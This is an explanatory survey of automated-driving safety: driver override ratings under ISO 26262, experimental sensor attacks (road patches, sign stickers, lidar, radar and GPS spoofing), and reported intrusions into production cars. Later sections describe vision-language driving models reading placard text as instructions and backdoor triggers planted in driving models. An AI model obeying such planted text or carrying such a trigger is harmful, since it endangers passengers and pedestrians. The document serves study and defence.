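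Doing nothing is safe in a Level 2 system only if the driver is ready to steer, although the advice to developers in the same post is that it is "always a safe option". In the bend of 500-metre radius at 50 mph, a car that stops steering carries straight on and leaves its lane after 1.34 seconds, the same time as a car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² on a straight road.

### How ISO 26262 rates the driver

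ISO 26262 rates controllability, which it defines as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with outside help. These people can include passengers and pedestrians as well as the driver.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | Simply controllable |
| C2 | Normally controllable |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |

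Analysts combine this class with severity and exposure classes to assign an integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Integrity levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

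The standard gives the result in a lookup table, which for classes of 1 and above is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Becker and colleagues apply this to a lane-centering system that steers too little and lets the car leave the road. In one example, a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway hits a rigid obstacle. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because cars spend much of their time on such roads. Controllability is C3 because nobody is ready to steer. The total is 10, so the system needs level D.

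Assuming an attentive driver lowers the requirement for the same hazard by two levels, to B. If severity and exposure stay the same, B implies C1, meaning that the driver can easily correct the car.

| Steering fault | Level 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D | D |
| Too much steering | D | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D | D |

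Protection against too much steering must meet level D even when the driver is attentive. This fits the timing calculation, because a strong sideways push can take the car out of its lane in under a second.

Becker and colleagues treat the inattentive driver as a separate case because reports of misuse made them doubt that a Level 2 driver could always take over immediately. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5, and chose controllability class C3 because some of these cars have no steering wheel.

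### Whether a driver can lower a security rating

The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, does not seem to account for the driver's ability to correct an error in the same way, at least not directly. The risk value that Breier and Hou describe has no separate factor for what the driver might do.

Companies may be able to account for driver intervention indirectly, because they have some freedom in how they rate impact. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), who adapted an existing risk model to the standard in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, found that it prescribes impact categories but no particular method for rating them. A company could perhaps argue that an attentive driver would turn a fatal collision into a minor one, and rate the impact moderate instead of severe. For a highly feasible attack, this would lower the risk value in Lautenbach and colleagues' matrix only from 5 to 4.

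Some researchers explicitly include the driver in security risk analysis. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* makes controllability a third factor whenever an attack could injure someone. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) report that TARA+ and THARA also include controllability, but object that TARA+ depends on a driver who can intervene and so does not fit Levels 4 and 5.

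Copying the ISO 26262 classes into a security analysis has another problem, because an attacker can choose when to strike. A fault that could kill but is dangerous only in an uncommon situation, where drivers normally cope, would be rated S3, E2 and C2. These total 7, which gives level A. An attacker can wait for that situation and strike when the driver has least time, so the low exposure no longer offers much protection and the C2 looks optimistic. Changing the ratings to E4 and C3 raises the total to 10, or level D. Neither standard includes this adjustment, but timing mattered in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, where acceleration attacks outside a critical window caused no hazard however long they lasted.

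### When the driver and the automation fail together

Suppose the automation makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the driver misses one such error in 100. Multiplying the two gives one uncorrected error in 100,000 hours. This is valid only if the driver is no more likely to miss an error at the times when the automation makes one. In general,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{automation errs}) \times P(\text{driver misses it} \mid \text{automation errs})$$

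and the second factor can be much larger than the driver's overall rate of inattention.

One reason is that good automation makes people stop checking it. Koopman argues that expecting drivers to react instantly to rare errors asks them to be superhuman. Suppose an improved system errs once in 10,000 hours, but its bored driver now misses one error in five. One error then goes uncorrected every 50,000 hours, twice the rate before the improvement.

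Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive, but it can fail. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns owners that the monitoring may not alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

An attack can also disable two safeguards at once. As an illustration, take 1,000 dangerous errors from unrelated causes. A warning sounds for 900 of them. The driver corrects 95% of the errors that come with a warning and 40% of those that don't. The number left uncorrected is

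$$900 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.60 = 105$$

Suppose that an attacker causes all 1,000 errors by falsifying the measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead, and that the warning uses the same measurement. The warning never sounds, and the driver misses 600 of the errors. An analyst who treated the warning as an independent safeguard would underestimate the danger almost sixfold.

The numbers are invented, but the lack of a warning is plausible, since openpilot's forward collision warning never activated during Zhou and colleagues' context-timed attacks. A warning system with its own sensor would help. A driver who is watching the road can also notice danger independently of the car's sensors, which is probably the best argument for human supervision.

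### The net value of override

People also override automation that is working correctly. A driver might mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake hard in front of a van, or grab the wheel during a lane change that was perfectly safe. The benefit of allowing override is therefore the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. Over a given distance, say a million miles, this is

$$V = E\,r\,h - M\,c\,k$$

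where $E$ is the number of dangerous errors by the automation, $r$ the share that the driver corrects in time and $h$ the average harm that each correction prevents. $M$ is the number of mistaken overrides, $c$ the chance that one of them causes a crash and $k$ the average harm of such a crash.

Suppose the automation makes 10 dangerous errors and the driver corrects 70% of them. The driver also makes 200 mistaken overrides, 1% of which cause a crash. If every crash does the same harm, override prevents 7 crashes and causes 2, a net gain of 5. Better automation might make only one dangerous error, and a less attentive driver might have a 40% chance of correcting it. Override then prevents 0.4 crashes on average and still causes 2. To break even, drivers would have to cut their mistaken overrides from 200 to 40. They may well override less as the automation improves, but $V$ can become negative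 if they don't.

The value of $h$ must also allow for corrections that go wrong. A driver who brakes to a halt to avoid a truck may end up stationary in a fast lane. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, new hazards of this kind occurred after corrections in up to two-thirds of one group of runs. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) proposes driving-simulator tests for two other problems, taking over too late and then steering too little, but gives no measured results.

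An attacker can raise $E$ in the formula by making the automation err, or lower $r$ by blocking the driver's correction. An attacker can also raise $M$ by triggering a false collision warning on an empty road, which prompts the driver to override automation that is working correctly.

### Attacks on the override itself

The override relies on its own sensors, wiring and software. In openpilot, pressing the brake pedal must immediately cancel the automation's permission to send commands, which requires the safety device to receive a signal that the pedal is down. An attacker who suppresses that signal could leave the automation engaged while the driver is braking. The driver might still be able to slow the car, since the pedal usually has its own physical connection to the brakes, but the system would still be steering. Comma.ai's post on its safety model notes that "Cars can overpower humans",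 so the strength of the motors has to stay limited even if the cancel signal fails. In a steer-by-wire car, which has no shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the driver's steering also reaches the road wheels only as a signal.

An attacker could instead forge a driver's input. A false brake press or steering-wheel torque reading could switch the automation off as if the driver had taken over. Becker and colleagues include a closely related fault, in which lane centering disengages while the driver is not paying attention and nobody is steering. A milder forgery could leave the automation on but falsely indicate to the monitoring system that the driver's hands are on the wheel, so the car would not alert a driver who was looking at a phone.

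An attacker may be able to force a handback without sending a false command. Many cars are designed to return control to the driver when they detect a fault, so dazzling a camera or jamming a signal could trigger a handback. A Level 2 system, unlike a Level 3 one, can disengage immediately, which would leave the driver 1.34 seconds in the bend described above. Becker and colleagues rate an improper transfer of control at integrity level B if a Level 2 driver is attentive, and at integrity level D if the driver is inattentive or the system is Level 3.

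Faults can occur at the same points. Becker and colleagues identified 211 potential component faults around lane centering, 63 of them in the driver's controls or in the sensors that check whether the driver is attentive.

Protecting the override against forgery can make it harder to use. A threshold of 3 newton-metres lets a startled or frail driver take control, but an accidental knock or a forged signal of the same size can also trigger the override. The car could require a second sign, such as a hand detected on the wheel, but then a single broken sensor could lock out a driver who was right to intervene. At Level 2, locking out the driver seems worse than accepting a false override, because the driver is the only fallback. A stricter test is easier to justify in a robotaxi that still has a steering wheel, since the person grabbing the wheel may be a passenger.

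## Physical experiments on sensors and perception models

The timing calculations used an assumed error size. Only experiments can show whether an attacker could cause such an error, and researchers have tested printed patterns, projected images, lasers and forged radio signals on real sensors. The tests range from a camera on a tripod in front of a paper road to a car on a private test track. An attack that works in one setting often fails in another, so the conditions of each test matter more than the reported success rate.

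### Patches on the road

Lane-centering software finds the lane lines in each camera frame, plots a path midway between them and steers along it. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents an adversarial patch designed to mislead this software. The patch looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the painted lines visible, but it makes the software detect lines that bend to one side, and the car follows the bend.

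Openpilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change, so even a badly wrong steering decision from a single frame moves the car only about 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph before the next frame arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the model in successive frames, while the car's drift keeps changing the camera's view. The researchers modelled this movement when they designed the pattern. They also assumed that the attacker knows the target system in full, which is realistic for openpilot because its code is public.

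An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average reaction time used in the timing analysis. The tests used images from 80 recorded driving scenarios, with the patch added digitally. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. On a highway, the car had to drift 0.735 metres to leave its lane. Covering that distance in 0.9 seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s². This is within the limit of roughly 2.5 m/s² implied by Comma.ai's current documentation, so a command limit of that size would not have stopped the drift.

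The patch has to be big. It worked in every scenario at 36 metres long, but in only about two-thirds of them at 12 metres. A plain white line drawn within the same 12 metres worked in 2.5% of scenarios. Researchers at Tencent had earlier used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane, but Sato and colleagues point out that the stretch of road they used had no real lane lines.

For a physical test, the team printed the road and the patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's camera unit at them. With the patch, the software computed a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° predicted at the design stage. Without it, the angle was 0.9° to the right. The effect held in 12 lighting conditions, from dusk to an overcast midday, but the camera and road were stationary.

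In a full-size test without a patch, the researchers fed false lane data from a simulation into openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry travelling at about 28 mph, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the attack and in none of the 10 without it. The lane-departure warning never sounded, because it relies on the same lane model as the steering. Toyota's forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The miniature test linked the patch to the steering decision, and the Camry test linked false lane data to a collision, but no single run covered the whole sequence from patch to collision.

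A driver would see a dirty patch of road, which few people treat as a warning. For the two subtler versions of the patch, fewer than 15% of the 100 people surveyed said they would take control 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. The driver can feel the car start to pull sideways, but by then less than a second may remain.

### Stickers on signs and vehicles

Attacks on traffic-sign recognition try to hide a real sign from the model or make it detect a false one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published sticker attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands to see whether such results apply to cars in general.

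The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public models and relied on the effect transferring to the cars. They ran the tests on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car approached a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker three times each.

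The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the same attacks on other public models in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is a major reason for this gap. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store the sign. Suppose the approach contains $m$ intervals long enough for this, and the attack works in each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

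$$P(\text{real sign hidden}) = p^m \qquad P(\text{false sign shown}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets a false one displayed 97% of the time. Memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide but false ones more likely to be displayed. In outdoor measurements on a public model, one attack hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average. Wang and colleagues estimated that, with memory taken into account, it would succeed 6.6% of the time.

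Memory cannot fully explain the result, though, because the only car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car the stickers fooled had it. Much of the result is probably due to differences between models, since a sticker tuned to a public model may have no effect on a carmaker's own.

The low test speed also helped the cars that remember signs. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at the test's 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances at the lower speed and 4 at the higher one. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would then hide the sign in about 10% of slow approaches and 66% of faster ones. The test could therefore underestimate the danger at normal speeds, at least for stickers that have some effect on the car's model.

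A driver would see an ordinary stop sign with stickers on it, and no icon on the dashboard. The missing icon is easy to overlook, but it does no harm if the driver reads the sign and stops. The failure matters more in a car that stops for signs by itself. Wang and colleagues measured only the display, so their results don't show what such a car would do.

Patches can also hide vehicles. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used public detector, indoors and outdoors. On a highway, failing to detect a vehicle would be the more dangerous error. A driver would see the vehicle and the pattern on it, but the only sign of the attack would be that the driver's own car did not slow down.

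### Projected images and aimed light

An attacker can also use light alone to change what the camera records. One method is to show a picture of a pedestrian, a vehicle or a false speed limit on an electronic display beside the road. The image is flat, but a model that identifies objects by their appearance may still classify it as real. According to Gupta and Passerone, such images can make a car brake hard or exceed the speed limit. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which a projector cast false signs onto a vehicle's cameras.

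Other methods change how a real sign looks. Gupta and Passerone report a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model read it as 80. Another attack uses a light that flickers too fast for the eye to notice. Because many cameras record an image row by row, the flicker can leave coloured stripes across the image of the sign. A third attack uses reflective patches that look harmless by day and disrupt recognition only when headlights shine on them at night.

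Each method works only under narrow conditions. The mirror needs sun at a suitable angle, the reflective patches need darkness, and the flicker has to suit the camera's timing. The methods also differ in how visible they are to a driver. Anyone looking at the road can see a phantom pedestrian on a display, and a car that brakes for one makes the error obvious. With the flickering light, the driver sees a normal sign and has no reason to suspect that the camera is recording something different.

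Blinding the camera is a cruder attack than showing it a convincing false image. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment in which a laser aimed at the depth camera of a small model car made its obstacle detection and braking worse. Software should recognise a washed-out image more easily than a convincing false one, but a Level 2 car may respond by suddenly handing control back to the driver, as described earlier.

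### Lidar: hidden and invented objects

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time $t$, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A delay of 100 nanoseconds moves an object 15 metres further away, so an attacker who returns pulses at the wrong moment can create false distances. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an early experiment in which relayed echoes of this kind made a lidar report two ghost walls.

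Adding false points to a lidar's data does not always make the perception software detect a false object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes replaying spoofed signals into the perception software of Baidu's Apollo, an automated driving system, which detected no obstacle. A real car about 7 metres ahead produced many more points, across a much wider angle, than the spoofing equipment of the time could. Spoofing equipment has since improved, and a 2024 press release, Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, describes tests on nine commercial lidars that found weaknesses in both early and later generations.

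*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding road test. Earlier attacks had worked from at most 15 metres, and none had kept a laser on a car approaching faster than about 5 km/h. The new equipment, placed 2 metres from the lane on a private road, tracked a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. The team assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. The special parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop cost another $11,400.

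In the main test, the attacker floods the lidar with pulses so that it loses the true echoes from one direction. At 60 km/h, this hid a pedestrian beside the lane at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is about the car's braking distance at that speed, so detecting the pedestrian then would leave no time to react. A human drove the car throughout, and the lidar's output did not control anything.

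Newer lidars have two features that make attacks harder, although manufacturers added them to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Random timing makes it hard to place a false object, because the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing. Pulse fingerprinting marks each outgoing signal with a changing interval, so the lidar can reject most pulses from other sources. The team designed a stronger attack that concentrates its pulses on the object to be hidden. In a stationary outdoor test, it hid a car from a lidar with fingerprinting 98% of the time.

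The road-test evidence for this stronger attack is weaker than the abstract suggests. At 20 to 30 metres and 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time with the attack and 51% without it. A clear difference appeared only between 30 and 40 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian 87% of the time with the attack and 47% without it.

The team also attacked a self-driving development vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, the attackers created a ghost wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The ghost wall requires a lidar with a predictable scan, which this vehicle had. The researchers consider a crash at road speed very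 likely to be feasible, but note that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections.

Researchers are also finding ways to attack lidar without a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated lidar output with electromagnetic interference. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) explores the use of mirrors. A mirror reflects a lidar pulse to another surface and back, so the lidar can place that surface behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

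Lidar uses infrared light, so people in the car would not see the attack itself. If the attack hides a parked car from the lidar, they can still see that car, but they would notice the danger only when their own vehicle failed to slow down. If the attack creates a ghost wall, the vehicle stops on an empty road, which is obvious to everyone. A robotaxi's remote assistant would also see an empty road through the cameras, but could not easily rule out that the lidar had detected something real.

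### Radar and satellite positioning

A typical car radar transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference $f$ between them gives the distance:

$$d = \frac{cf}{2S}$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. An attacker who transmits a similar signal with the right offset changes $f$, and therefore the distance the radar measures. In the 2014 test mentioned in the threat analysis, a true echo from 121 metres would take 0.81 microseconds to arrive, while one from the false distance of 15 metres would take 0.10 microseconds. To make an object appear nearer than the transmitter, the attacker has to predict the radar's signal instead of recording and repeating it.

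That result and the later one with matching false distances and speeds were both measured at the radar's output, so they show what an attacker can make the sensor report but not whether a car would brake. A driver would see an empty road and perhaps feel sudden braking, or see a truck that the car was not slowing down for.

A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 3 metres. The signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with forged ones. According to *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, the vehicle then deviates from its route. The effect on steering depends on the design. A Level 2 car that stays centred using painted lane lines hardly needs satellites for this, whereas a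 robotaxi that follows a detailed map must locate itself to within a fraction of a lane.

Robotaxis can check their satellite-derived position by matching lidar scans against a stored map, but attackers can interfere with this too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world tests on ground vehicles in which false lidar points caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width, in all three matching methods tested. The attacker first looks for places where the map match is weakest, such as those with few distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) proposes a successor meant to work regardless of the surroundings. These errors are in the calculated position, so a car that also followed lane lines with a camera might stay in its lane.

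A passenger might notice if the screen showed the car on the wrong road, or if the car missed an exit. A position error of a few metres would be much harder to see on the screen, and the first sign might be the car drifting towards the kerb.

### Driving models that read language

Some newer designs include a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and produces text, such as an instruction to slow down for a cyclist. Such a model can also read words in the scene, and it might mistake text on a placard for an instruction, a possible weakness that older sign detectors lack. An attacker would need neither an optimised pattern nor access to the model's design. A driver could read the same words but would have little reason to suspect that they could affect the car.

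The effect on the road would depend on how the car uses the model's answer. A wrong answer is a nuisance if it only explains the car's behaviour to a passenger. If the planner uses it as an instruction, it could change the car's speed or path, although an emergency braking system with its own sensor could still intervene.

An attacker who supplies the model can cause failures more reliably by training a hidden rule into it. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) considers an outside company that does this before selling a model to a carmaker. When a football appears in the street, the model outputs an instruction to accelerate, possibly towards the children playing with the ball. The model performs well when there is no football, so ordinary acceptance tests would not reveal the rule.

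### Triggers planted in training

The football is an example of a planted trigger, also called a backdoor. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, or changes the finished model, so that a chosen cue produces a chosen error. Unlike the designer of an adversarial patch, this attacker has to tamper with the model before it goes into the car, but the cue can be an everyday object or condition. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a 2019 attack in which rain made a model read red lights as green. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, the trigger is the way other vehicles move, so there is no suspicious object to find afterwards.

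Attackers can also plant a trigger outside training. George Mason University (2025) reports that Qiang Zeng, Xiang Li and colleagues did so by changing a single bit in a model from 0 to 1. The announcement opens with a car speeding past a stop sign, which illustrates the danger but is not a road test result.

One trigger experiment did use a real vehicle, a pre-release version of a commercial automated vehicle. According to *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attack worked in 8 of 10 runs. In three of those eight, the vehicle warned and braked, but only in the last half second. A person relying on that warning would have had half a second to react, while the average reaction time is 2.5 seconds.

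A SuperNet is a family of models, or subnetworks, that share most of their parameters. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. If an attacker poisons a SuperNet in the usual way, the trigger works in nearly every subnetwork, and a tester can find it in any of them. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confines the trigger to a chosen subnetwork and others very similar to it, so the trigger could stay dormant until the car switched to its storm subnetwork. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on two image datasets, one of traffic signs and one of everyday objects.

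The reported success rates are for image classification, and making a system mislabel a sign falls far short of controlling the steering. Georgia Tech's press release from early 2026, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, goes much further, claiming that the trigger gives attackers control of the vehicle and that they could threaten to crash a taxi with passengers inside. It also claims that any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI could be affected, although the attack works only on vehicles that use a SuperNet.

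In the paper, testers needed to sample 66 subnetworks on average to find the trigger, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If they sample at random, an average of 66 implies that the trigger works in about 1.5% of subnetworks. These figures are less alarming than the press release's comparison to finding one needle among 10 quintillion straws, roughly the number of possible subnetworks. Testing 66 times as many models is expensive, but a carmaker could probably afford it, provided that its test can detect the trigger in a subnetwork where it works.

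A driver would see rain, a football or a mark on a sign, none of which looks like an attack. If the trigger makes the car misread a speed limit, the driver may never learn of the error.

### From a fooled model to a fooled car

A perception model typically processes one frame or one scan at a time, but a car acts on information gathered over time and often from several sensors. Tracking software can keep track of an object for up to about 3 seconds after detection fails, so hiding a pedestrian in every other frame may have no effect. Tracking protects less well against false objects, because a few frames of a false wall may be enough to cause hard braking. A tracker could wait for more detections before it registers a new object, but then the car would also brake later for real ones.

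Distance and light change as a car approaches a sign, and an attack's strength can vary irregularly with them. Wang and colleagues tested sticker attacks on a public model, and one hid a stop sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres, 3% at 15 to 20 metres, and 75% at 25 to 30 metres. An average over those distances would obscure the low rate at 15 to 20 metres, where a car would detect the sign.

When a vehicle combines data from several sensors (sensor fusion), an attack on one sensor can make it disagree with the others. For example, a laser that hides a parked car from the lidar does not hide it from the camera. The outcome then depends on which sensor the software gives more weight. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how sensor attacks lead to driving errors, lists conditions under which a hidden object results in a collision. The spoofing has to be almost continuous, the object has to be close,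 and the lidar has to carry the most weight in the fusion.

Fusion can also fail if the attacker makes the sensors' data match. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that places false lidar points where they match an object in the camera image. Its designers tested it on three lidar-only models and five that combined camera and lidar. Another attack used 3D-printed objects designed to mislead the camera and lidar at once.

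The table sets out which parts of the chain from attack to crash the main tests covered.

| Test | Physical attack on a real sensor | Full-size vehicle | Software controlled the vehicle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch, paper model | Yes | No | No | Stationary |
| False lane data, Camry | No, data inserted in software | Yes | Yes | About 28 mph |
| Stickers on signs, four cars | Yes | Yes | No, only the display mattered | 5 mph |
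| Lidar, hidden pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No, a human drove | Up to 37 mph |
| Lidar, Autoware vehicle | Yes | Yes, a development platform | Yes | 3 to 9 mph |

None of these tests combines a physical attack with software control at ordinary road speeds, largely because crashing cars at 60 km/h is dangerous and few universities can afford it. Some work from 2026 uses small model cars instead, including the laser-blinding test and *Beyond Crash* (2026), which examines how an attacker could hijack an end-to-end driving model. A model car lets researchers follow an attack from the sensor to the wheels, but its camera height, speed and stopping distance are very different from those of a real car.

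### What the percentages measure

Many of the success rates come from only a few runs. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three of three tries one time in 20. By the same calculation, an attack that fails in all three could still work up to 63% of the time. The 10 collisions in the Camry test are stronger evidence and suggest a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions.

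In these experiments, the researchers chose the road, the weather and the attacker's position, and in several tests they gave the attacker full knowledge of the target. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often drivers will encounter one.

The tests also leave out the driver's response. In the road-patch study, the researchers did not time anyone's reactions. Some drivers with their hands on the wheel would probably have kept the Camry away from the boxes, while others might have steered too late or too far. The car hit the boxes, which were cardboard for safety, ten times with no driver intervening, so the tests cannot show how many of those collisions a driver would have prevented.

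## Reported intrusions into production vehicles

The attacks in the previous section mostly deceived a car's sensors from outside. An intruder who breaks into the car's computers, or into the maker's servers, can send commands directly. Security researchers have done this to ordinary production cars several times, with very different results. Often the intruder can only read data or work the door locks, but sometimes they can disable the vehicle, for example by stopping it from starting. The most dangerous result is control of the steering or brakes while the car is moving, because the driver's override may then come too late or not work at all.

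### The first demonstrations

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a laptop to the diagnostic port of a production car and sent messages over its CAN bus. On a closed runway, they could slam on the brakes or stop them from working while the driver pressed the pedal. The driver could still steer. In 2011 the same group broke in remotely through the car's Bluetooth and cellular connections, answering sceptics who had pointed out that someone with access to the inside of a car could simply cut the brake lines. General Motors, the car's maker, took nearly five years to protect the affected cars fully.

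In the best-known case, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. They reached its infotainment system, or head unit, over the mobile phone network. They disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving at highway speed. He could steer and brake but not accelerate, and the road had no shoulder to pull onto. Later, while he was driving slowly in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch.

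Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), a Polish news article, says the attackers gained control of the steering, throttle and brakes. This is broadly right, but at the time the steering attack worked only in reverse gear. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. The mobile carrier also blocked the attack route through its network, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update.

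### Flaws in accounts and servers

Many later disclosures concern the websites and servers that let owners control a car from their phones. In 2024, Curry and four other researchers found that anyone could register as a dealer on a Kia website (*Hacking Kia*). Anyone with a dealer account could look up a car's owner and reassign the car to someone else. Starting from a number plate, the researchers could take over a car's account in about 30 seconds, whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected services.

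They could then locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it remotely, and sound the horn. On some models they could also access a camera. The flaw affected most Kias made after 2013, though on many of the older ones they could only track the car. A driver could still steer and brake as usual. The owner received no notice that a stranger had been added to the account.

The researchers reported the flaw on 11 June. Kia said on 14 August that it had fixed the flaw, and told them that nobody had used it maliciously.

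The Subaru case was similar, but the researchers got in through a portal for the company's staff. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the portal let an outsider reset an employee's password, and that its second login check was easy to bypass. He and Shubham Shah could then start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see where a car had been over the past year, to within 5 metres, including about 1,600 locations for Curry's mother's Impreza. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the first report, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

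Curry needed only a stolen staff login, because Subaru's staff could already look up customers and change who had access to a vehicle. He did not break any protection inside the car. He doubts that such systems can be made really secure while so many employees have such broad access.

In November 2026, Shah and Curry published another case, involving two carmakers they agreed not to name. The companies' login servers still accepted the default administrator password, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*. Shah found a separate flaw in the Australian systems, and together the flaws exposed cars in Australia, Canada and the United States, according to Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık*, a Turkish news report. The pair could again unlock, start, stop and track cars. El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*, an Arabic news report, says that they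 could not control steering, brakes or acceleration while a car was being driven. They had reported the flaws early in the year, and both companies fixed them in about two hours.

The "stop" command in these cases is probably less dangerous than it sounds. In an owner's app, it normally switches off an engine that the app has started, and Curry does not claim in either post that it could cut the engine of a moving car. In earlier work on more than a dozen car companies, Curry and others found flaws that would have let an attacker locate, unlock and disable the starters of an estimated 15.5 million vehicles. Disabling the starter could leave someone stranded, but it would not take control away from a person who is already driving.

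### Break-ins through Bluetooth

In 2025, the company PCAutomotive demonstrated a more dangerous intrusion on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Its researchers got into the car's internal network through the infotainment system's Bluetooth connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). The attack needed some action by the user, though TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* reports that the company thought this would be easy to get. Once inside, the attacker could control the car over the internet.

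Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the researchers could turn the steering wheel whether the car was parked or moving. They could also work the horn, mirrors, windows, wipers and door locks. TechSpot lists braking among the functions under remote control, but Centro reports that the attack did not reach the brakes or the throttle. Centro's account seems more likely, because it explicitly rules out the brakes and because the subtitle of the researchers' own slides, *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025), mentions only control of "critical body elements".

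If so, a driver could still slow down, and might be able to hold the wheel against the motor. How much that helps depends on the car's speed and how hard the motor pushes. As in the earlier timing examples, a strong push can take the car out of its lane before the driver reacts, even if the brakes work. BeyondMachines' *Researchers demonstrate Nissan Leaf electric vehicle vulnerable to remote hacking, takeover* reported that Nissan had not disclosed whether it had fixed the flaws or would do so, and advised owners to ask a dealer for an update.

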